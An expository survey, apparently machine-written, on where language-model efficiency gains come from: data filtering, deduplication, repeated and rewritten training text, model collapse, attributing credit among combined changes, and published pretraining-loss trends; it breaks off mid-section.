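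To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to imitate 410,000 of these ratings and used the rest to check it. Rating all 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb corpus with the small model took 6,000 GPU-hours, and the 1.3 trillion tokens that scored 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU after training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and 33% after training on the same amount of unselected FineWeb text. On a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

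### What filtering saves

The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It needed about 300 billion tokens, roughly eight times as many, to reach the same score on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and on their own corpus, using the same recipe. The model trained on 140 billion tokens of their corpus beat the one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on all three of their measures, so the compute-equivalent gain of their filter over FineWeb-Edu's was slightly more than 2.

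Li and colleagues' better-known figure, 6.6, comes from comparing their 7-billion-parameter model with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. Their model scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, and Meta's scored 66.2% after 15 trillion. This comparison is much looser, because Meta trained its model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far past the point where more tokens are an efficient use of compute, and because the final mix of training text for Li and colleagues' model included extra mathematics. Their models were also weaker than Meta's at programming and mathematics.

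The measured gain also depends on the test. Models trained on unselected FineWeb text were better at predicting ordinary web pages and social media posts than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, but worse at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. If progress is measured by next-token loss over broad web text, a filter that improves exam results could therefore appear to be a step backwards.

### Duplicates

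Removing duplicates seems the safest kind of selection, but Penedo and colleagues found that it can go wrong. Their method, MinHash, turns every run of five words on a page into a number with a hash function and keeps the smallest. If two pages have a fraction s of their five-word runs in common, their smallest numbers match with probability s. They computed 112 such numbers per page, in 14 groups of 8, and treated two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers in any group matched. The probability of that is

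1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and over 99.9% for s = 0.9.

Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web at once, starting with the newest, cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but the model trained on the result hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and badly formatted text. Good pages probably stay online and appear in many snapshots, so removing duplicates leaves an old snapshot with mostly pages that didn't last. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that a few dozen copies of a page do no harm.

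### Cleaner text or less repetition

A strict filter leaves less text, so a large model has to read it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the cost. With 8.7 billion parameters and the same compute, four passes over 44 billion tokens gave a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion. They fitted a formula for the effective amount of data:

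D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the unique data, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. The total cannot exceed 16 times the unique data, however many passes the developer makes.

Suppose a developer plans to train on 4 trillion tokens and can choose between a filter that leaves 1 trillion and a stricter one that leaves 250 billion. The looser filter gives four passes and 3.7 trillion effective tokens, while the stricter one gives sixteen passes and 2.6 trillion. The stricter filter is worthwhile only if its text is at least 1.4 times as useful per token. The best threshold therefore depends on the compute budget, as *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues for models trained on images and text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that keeping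 the quarter of the text that a small model predicted best, and repeating it almost twice, improved benchmark scores, but removing duplicates and repeating the rest four times did not. They also found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on language tasks, so code can supplement a small corpus.

Their formula is too optimistic for heavy repetition, because it implies that an extra pass never hurts. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with models that had read the same text once, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss. These were nearly all runs with little unique text per parameter. Relative to fresh text at equal compute, the extra loss in bits per byte was about

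0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) · N / U

where R now counts all passes, including the first, and N is the number of parameters. The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The number of passes at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones was about four or five for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. With a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The models were small, but the formula gives a reason to expect less tolerance in larger ones: a bigger model on the same text has a larger z.

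Repetition also complicates small experiments. In DataComp-LM, the pool grows in proportion to the training budget, so a given filter leads to the same number of passes over the data at every scale, and dataset rankings at small and large scale agreed closely. A developer with a fixed supply of good text has to repeat it more often as the training budget grows. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes failed predictions about data mixtures to this difference, since a scarce source used once in a small run may be repeated many times in the full run. The remedy is to shrink every source in the small experiment until the scarce one repeats as often as it will at full scale.

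### Rewriting documents

Rewriting provides another version of a document where the model would otherwise see the same one again. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, used this procedure:

1. Take a passage from C4, a noisy web corpus.
2. Ask Mistral-7B, a model already tuned to follow instructions, to rewrite it in one of four styles: for a toddler, like Wikipedia, in terse and difficult language, or as questions and answers.
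3. Limit each piece to 300 tokens, because longer rewrites often lost information.
4. Train on original and rewritten text in equal parts, so that the new model also learns to handle typing errors and untidy pages.

"Rephrasing the Web" reports that pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model was about three times faster on a mixture of original web text and text rewritten by Mistral-7B. Models trained on the mixture averaged 49.4% on eight general tasks, compared with about 47.4% for models trained on either 85 billion or 170 billion tokens of original text. About 40% of the two-point gain came from a single test of truthfulness. The speedup also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. By the usual rules of thumb, Mistral-7B uses about 14 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so rewriting 85 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as training the 1.3-billion-parameter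 model on 300 billion tokens. For a model a hundred times larger, that would be negligible next to the training compute, and several models can share one rewritten corpus.

*RePro* (2025) ran a fairer test. Its comparison model trained on the best original text with as much compute as rewriting and training used together, and it still did worse in all five categories of task. But that model had about 1 billion parameters and read 115 billion tokens, so a larger one would probably have made better use of the extra compute.

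Two large studies tested which kinds of rewriting help. In one, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on the original, while models trained only on rewritten text were no faster. The original text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so a good filter would also have given part of this gain.

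At Hugging Face, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used filtered text and compared prompts. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens. In the rewriting runs, half of the text was high-rated FineWeb pages and the other half was a rewritten version of such pages:

| Training text | Average of 12 benchmarks |
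|---|---|
| High-rated FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DataComp-LM corpus only | 13.77 |
| Half Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half lists of questions and answers | 14.45 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Half mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

Rewriting training text into structured formats led to higher test scores than plain paraphrasing, but part of the gain comes from the formats' similarity to the tests. With the best generator, the table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average across twelve tests. Scores on two common-sense tests fell below those from training on the DataComp-LM corpus.

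Estimates of the best share of rewritten text differ. Kang and colleagues found about 30%, measured by loss on varied natural text, while Niklaus and colleagues found 60% to 80%, measured by benchmarks. A higher share of text in the style of the tests should help more on benchmarks. Both groups found that the rewriting model need not be large. Kang and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 8 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues saw little beyond 1 billion, and the small differences among larger models were close to the variation between repeated runs. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, whereas an earlier project using a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens.

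Rewriting can also produce usable training text from pages that a filter would reject. *From Data to Device* (2026), the report on a German-language model with 2.7 billion parameters, describes using Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of low-rated text into 73 billion. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that were originally rated higher.

These tests mix two benefits, more variety and a better style. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, separated them by measuring loss on the original kind of web text, where a style closer to the benchmarks could not help. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million real tokens for as long as training kept helping. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate is equivalent to having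 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised the estimate to 1.64 times, and inserting model-written explanations between the parts of each document raised it to 1.80.

The 32 rewrites contain about 3.7 billion tokens and replace fewer than 100 million real ones, so the method suits a developer who has run out of text but still has compute. Some of the gain may also come from knowledge that the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained from its own much larger training set. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work without that advantage, but they have not trained a rewriting model on only the same 200 million tokens.

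### Generating new text

A model that generates text from a topic or a few keywords has no source document to keep it accurate, so the quality of its text depends on what the model knows. Kang and colleagues had Mistral-7B write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Models trained only on these chapters had a clearly higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture of web text and one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks never did. For small models and training budgets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

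Generated text can also be too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 word problems generated by Qwen3 and found that 7,619 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, whose fine-tuning had included rewriting tasks, produced 1,897 different openings. Only 68% of SmolLM2's sampled outputs contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen3's. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher, so variety seems to have mattered more than following the instructions.

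Niklaus and colleagues list models from Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Qwen team among those whose pretraining included hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. The data company DatologyAI reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its rewriting method helped produce a 7-trillion-token corpus for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B. It also claims that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its text beat an 8-billion-parameter one trained on Cosmopedia, a generated corpus. Cosmopedia is a weak baseline, however, because it scored well below ordinary filtered web text in Niklaus and colleagues' tests.

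### Model collapse

If models write a growing share of the text that later models learn from, errors could build up over generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that each generation loses some of the rarer content of the original data, which they call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, and the successor learns only from those documents, neither it nor any later model can recover the fact.

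The argument assumes that each generation's text replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic text accumulates beside the real data. A simple case shows the reason. Let each generation estimate one number by averaging its data, and let each new batch of data scatter around the previous estimate w_{i−1} with a random error e_i. If the new batch replaces the old data, then

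w_i = w_{i−1} + e_i

and after ten generations the variance of the estimate is ten times that of a single error. If every batch stays in the corpus, the newest is only one of i batches, and the average works out as

w_i = w_{i−1} + e_i / i

The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of a single error. This factor is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65.

Synthetic data can harm a model even when its error stays bounded. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues found that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained on the real data alone, because synthetic text comes to dominate the corpus. The same paper cites a result that training stays stable when the synthetic share is small, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats the proportion of real data as decisive. *Learning from Synthetic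 Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that accumulation can hide losses in particular skills. It compared Llama 3 8B's individual skills on school mathematics problems before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, and warns that such drift in skills can erode rarer abilities over repeated rounds.

Experiments at pretraining scale are more reassuring, but they cover only one generation. Kang and colleagues describe earlier work in which as little as 1% synthetic text harmed a model with 124 million parameters. In their own experiments, they found no such damage from rewritten web text, although generated textbooks did show the pattern the theory predicts. This difference fits the argument about rare facts, since a rewrite starts from a real page and can preserve unusual content that a model would seldom produce unprompted.

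Developers can choose how much synthetic text they add, but they can't control how much is already on the web. One safeguard is to keep old crawls. The DataComp-LM pool contains only pages collected before 2023, when little text on the web came from chatbots, but a model trained on it alone would have no information about later events.

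## Experiments that compare several routes at once

Developers of a new language model usually improve the training text and the optimiser and revise the architecture at the same time. Even with exact measurements, it is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the effect of one depends on which others are already in place.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a baseline model scores 70. Change A alone raises the score to 74, change B alone raises it to 75, and the two together raise it to 77. A adds 4 points to the baseline but only 2 to a model that already has B. Summing the gains from testing each change alone gives 4 + 5 = 9 points, more than the 7 actually gained. Summing the losses from removing each change from the finished model gives 2 + 3 = 5 points, less than the 7 gained.

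The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a change's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the changes:

value of A = average over all orders of (score just after adding A − score just before)

This gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for A and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 for B, and the values always add up to the total. When gains are measured as factors of compute saved, the same averaging works on their logarithms. But the method needs a trained model for every combination, which means 64 models for six changes and 1,024 for ten. The averages also don't measure how much a change would add to a particular model. If a model already contains B, adding A gains 2, not 3.

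Some changes are useful only in combination. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the method and the problems are each useless without the other. The Shapley value would give each of them half the credit, but that is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't measure which one mattered more.

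### Unequal tuning

A comparison can also go wrong because the experimenter has tuned one system more carefully than the other. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested this on three recurrent designs. One was the LSTM. The recurrent highway network runs several processing steps for each token, and the third design, the NAS cell, came out of an automated search through thousands of candidates. Published results put both newer designs ahead of the LSTM. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner, which adjusted the learning rate, the dropout rates and a few other settings over as many as 1,500 trials. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, where lower is better, for models of 24 to 28 million parameters:

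| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three models improved, but the LSTM improved most and moved from last place to first. Runs with different random starts varied by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. They suspect that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM, an imbalance that is hard to avoid when developing a new design.

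On Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia text somewhat larger than the Penn Treebank, an LSTM with 10 million parameters reached a perplexity of 83.2 with the settings chosen for the Penn Treebank and 69.1 with settings chosen for Wikitext-2. That difference of 14 is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs at that size. But both datasets are tiny, and much of the tuning served to prevent overfitting, which matters far less for a model trained once on trillions of tokens. On a larger dataset, the LSTM and the highway network were nearly tied.

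### Image classifiers: recipe against architecture

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) describe a published accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and noise, which includes the luck of picking the best of many attempts. They kept the architecture almost fixed, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 that later papers often use as a baseline. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75.3% with the original recipe and 76.1% in a widely used software library. Their best recipe, which included RandAugment, mixup and a different optimiser and loss, raised it to 80.4%.

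That recipe made 600 passes over the images, against the standard recipe's 90, so it used almost seven times as much compute. The shortest recipe is better evidence of how much the methods themselves help. It made 100 passes over smaller images, used a little under 60% of the standard recipe's FLOP, and still reached 78.1% accuracy.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, added eight changes of recipe and two of architecture to a deeper network, ResNet-200, one at a time:

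| Change, in the order added | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 90 passes | 79.0% | |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 passes | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (slightly softened labels) | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers) | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| RandAugment | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | −0.3 |
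| Lower weight decay | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (architecture) | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D (architecture) | 83.4% | +0.5 |

Bello and colleagues credit training methods with three quarters of the improvement, 3.2 points out of 4.4. The gains listed for individual changes are much less reliable because they depend on the order in which the changes were added. Longer training lowered accuracy only because it came before the methods that prevent overfitting. Lower weight decay has the largest listed gain, but its effect depends on the other regularisers. In a separate test on ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point without other regularisation and by 0.1 with RandAugment and label smoothing, but raised it by 0.5 when dropout was also used. On ResNet-200 with all four regularisers, that test found a gain of only 0.2, on a different set of images. RandAugment's listed gain of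 0.4 therefore probably understates the effect of augmentation, since some of the later gain from weight decay depended on it. The three-quarters share might also change if the two architectural changes were added first.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, used a similar method to investigate why vision Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. A modern training recipe with 300 passes over the data raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then copied design choices from Swin, a Transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, but did not add attention. Enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 positions added 0.7 points, as did removing most of the activation functions. Using separate layers to shrink the image made training diverge, but with extra normalisation steps the same change added 0.5 points. The final network,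 ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for Swin, with about the same FLOP per image.

The recipe thus accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points and the architecture for 3.2. Wightman and colleagues reached 79.8% with the unmodified ResNet-50, using a different recipe of the same length. Measured against that result, the architecture's share would fall to 2.2 points, unless ConvNeXt also improved under a recipe tuned for it. The ConvNeXt result also weakens the case for attention in image recognition, because the comparison that seemed to favour attention had also changed the recipe and a dozen small design choices. ConvNeXt kept a small lead over Swin when both were trained on about 14 million images, so the result was not limited to small datasets.

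Using one recipe for both architectures does not settle which is better. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of about the same size, with 300 passes each:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scores higher than the other when both are trained with its own recipe. Moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right gains 0.5 points, of which Shapley values would attribute 0.45 to the architecture and 0.05 to the recipe. The recipe's share is small because changing the recipe moved the two networks in opposite directions, by 0.7 and 0.8 points, and these effects nearly cancel. Comparing each network under its best recipe is fairer, and DeiT-S then leads by 0.5 points.

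That lead is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from 100 random starts, and its accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points between single runs are much less certain, as are several differences of that size in the table from Bello and colleagues, which averages two runs.

### Too few runs: the case of Rainbow

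Chance matters much more in reinforcement learning, where an agent's early luck affects what it goes on to experience. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six improvements to DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program:

- Double Q-learning picks the next action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.
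- Prioritised replay reuses the experiences with the largest prediction errors more often.
- Dueling networks estimate the value of a situation and the advantage of each action separately.
- Multi-step learning adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate.
- Distributional learning predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of the average.
- Noisy networks add learned random noise to the parameters, so that the agent explores.

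"Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports median scores over 57 Atari games, with each game's score scaled so that random play is 0% and a human expert is 100%. DQN scored 79%, the best single improvement to DQN scored 164%, and Rainbow, which combines several improvements, scored 223%. Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames, out of a full run of 200 million.

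"Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also removed each component from the full Rainbow agent in turn. The median human-normalised score fell most without prioritised replay or multi-step learning, less without distributional learning or noisy networks, and hardly at all without dueling networks or double Q-learning. Yet adding double Q-learning alone to DQN had raised the median from 79% to 117%. It probably made little difference in Rainbow because the agent could not predict returns outside the range from −10 to 10, and actual returns were often higher, which left no overestimates to correct. Neither result measures the value of double Q-learning in general, because its effect depends on the other components.

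Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, repeated the experiment on small tasks, where it was practical to run each version 10 to 100 times. They also found that the full combination was the best all-round agent, but adding distributional learning alone to DQN sometimes hurt, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped. Replacing DQN's usual loss with plain squared error improved DQN on all of these tasks, occasionally beyond the full Rainbow. The baseline had therefore been weaker than it needed to be, at least on these tasks.

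In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate that properly testing one agent on all 57 Atari games, with five runs each, takes 34,200 GPU-hours. They report that the original Rainbow results came from a single run.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known agents 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with only two to three hours of play, then drew small groups of runs at random to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median score varied so much that detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs per agent, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five. Some rankings were probably wrong. An agent called CURL had appeared better than an earlier one, DER, but its developers had scored it by its best result during training instead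 of its final one. When both agents were scored the same way, DER did better.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. It varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does, and a few games with enormous scores cannot dominate it as they can the mean. The paper also recommends a confidence interval, computed by resampling the runs for each game thousands of times.

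These methods cast doubt on several accepted results. On the full Atari benchmark, the confidence interval for the original distributional agent overlapped heavily with that of plain DQN trained with the Adam optimiser, so some of the improvement credited to the new objective may come from the optimiser. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most of the agents examined, including the augmentation methods RAD and DrQ, did not reliably beat the ones they were supposed to improve on. Rainbow's lead over DQN is still far too large to be due to chance, though chance may well explain the ranking of its weaker components.

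### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly corpora

The most direct comparison of model and data improvements in language-model pretraining dates from September 2026. The experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and each includes the architecture, optimiser, weight initialisation and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages a classifier selected from a much larger crawl. The experimenters trained every recipe on every corpus, making 49 combinations, with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. They also trained some of these combinations at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three random seeds.

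Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They calculated compute-equivalent gains by finding the smallest compute budget at which a newer recipe or corpus matched the older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model recipes over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain and models one third.

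The paper describes the two gains as mostly independent. A formula that adds one number for the recipe to one for the corpus accounts for 88% of the variance among the 49 scores. This is reasonable evidence that new data can be useful without a new architecture, but the formula has 13 adjustable numbers, and each score comes from a single run.

The compute savings from better data and better models overlap. The separate gains multiply to 44, but moving from the 2019 data and model recipe straight to the 2025 versions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. If each separate gain was measured with the other route at its 2019 version, then changing the data first saves a factor of 12, and changing the model recipe second saves 1.25. In the opposite order, the model recipe saves 3.7 and the data saves 4. Data therefore contributes more in either order,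 but only slightly more when the model recipe changes first. The Shapley values, which average over the two orders, would be about 7 for data and 2.1 for models.

The experiment favours data in several ways, most of which the experimenters point out. A small model has little capacity and gains a great deal from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb text of mixed quality and would have to repeat a strictly filtered corpus many times. Many architectural changes exist to make large runs possible. Normalisation steps that keep a huge model stable may not save any compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Designs that handle long texts or generate text more efficiently also show no benefit, because the experiment counted only training compute. Some instability did appear even at this scale, as the GPT-3 recipe produced sudden gradient spikes on one corpus.

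The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied corpus with medical papers, legal opinions and program code, scored much lower than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist of general questions in English. At the largest budget, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below GPT-2's even though it had a lower loss on held-out text. Much of the 12-fold gain from data may therefore come from text that resembles the tests, as with other filters that favour educational pages. But the experiment leaves out synthetic data and problems written by paid experts, which laboratories now use heavily, so it could also understate the gain from better data.

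### Data progress and the falling cost of GPT-2

Some researchers had already argued that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites one version of this argument, which compares Qwen3 with Llama 2. The two models have nearly the same architecture, but Qwen3 scores far higher on benchmarks, and its training text is much closer to the benchmark tasks. In effect, the developers of such models train them for the tests. Outsiders easily overlook this because nobody releases a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data, which would show how much scale alone achieves.

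The comparison is suggestive but uncontrolled, since Qwen3's dataset is also larger. The comments on the essay raised a similar puzzle. Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021, matched the score of two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of their compute. The gap might be due to DeepMind having about 20 times as much text from books, or to better settings that it never published. Separating the two explanations requires training models on each combination of recipe and corpus, rather than comparing finished models.

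The essay's own estimate for core changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, under 10 times without the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, is a product of rough guesses. It allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixtures of experts, under 1.5 for five smaller changes together and about 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small open project by Karpathy. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on 32 chips for a week. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less, and the essay suggests this split:

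| Source of the saving | Factor | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Faster code for the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total and, more loosely, the hardware factor are based on measurements. Factors of 10 for the algorithm and 4 for data would also give 600. Still, the essay's guesses of 8 for data and 5 for the algorithm date from February 2026, seven months before the crossed experiment measured 12.0 for data and 3.7 for the algorithm. The two pairs are close enough to make both more believable.

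### Why architecture leads in one study and data in another

Gundlach and colleagues found that the step from LSTMs to the Transformer accounted for 72% of the progress they could explain, which seems to contradict the crossed experiment's 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from models. Most of the conflict arises because their history begins with recurrent networks, while the crossed experiment begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Without the step from the LSTM, their total gain falls from a factor of 3,360 to about 9.5, most of it from Chinchilla's rule. The remaining factor of 2.6 is not far from the crossed experiment's 3.7. The studies roughly agree that changes to the Transformer after 2018 brought modest savings.

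If the crossed experiment had included an LSTM from 2016, architecture might well have had the largest effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold gap between an LSTM and a modern Transformer at less compute than the experiment's largest budget, and the gap was growing. Starting from a corpus of the same period would also have increased the effect of data, perhaps enormously, because a model can't learn broad knowledge from a few million words of newspaper text, however much compute it uses.

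The experiments also measure success differently. Gundlach and colleagues used the loss on web pages and left data out of their total, so their shares cover only the other routes. A well-filtered corpus improves scores on a general-knowledge benchmark more than it improves the loss on ordinary web text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* tentatively credits most software progress to better data and much of the measured efficiency gain to a few scaled-up changes. Both claims can be true, because a loss-based estimate mostly captures the scaled-up changes and a benchmark also captures the better data.

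Scale has an effect in the same direction. The factor of 352 for the Transformer applies at about 10²² FLOP, over a thousand times the budget of the crossed experiment, and depends on a long extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers in which a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵.

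Davidson also guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months against their own recent models. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM would not count on that measure, since no laboratory has an LSTM as its previous model. In a history of the field, it is reasonable to credit the Transformer with most of the efficiency gains since 2012, but the 12.0 and the 3.7 are more useful to a developer deciding what to improve next at the same scale.

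## Pretraining and reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories

The crossed experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP and covered only pretraining. For commercial models, outsiders long had little evidence besides benchmark scores, which combine the effects of pretraining and post-training. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their main models, going back to 2022 and 2023. Laboratories measure this loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts, so a gain that appears in the benchmark scores but not in the loss probably came from post-training.

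### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are the same task. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss lets the program store the same text in fewer bits.

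*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token, or 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits. OpenAI also found that a chain of thought does not lower a model's loss, so loss does not capture most of what reasoning training adds.

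*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the pretraining losses of 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Two straight lines fitted to the losses meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

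The slow trend line averages over two different periods. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

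The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, whose loss was about 0.876 according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-5.5, from 2026, has a similar loss. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on the starting point. Between GPT-4.5 and the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.12 in at most 21 months, or about 0.07 a year, which is three times the old rate rather than seven times.

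Pretraining may have kept improving during the plateau. A developer can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model, and a chart of loss against date does not show that saving.

### What could explain the faster fall

The break in 2026 could come from more compute, better data, a better architecture or optimiser, or a quirk of the test.

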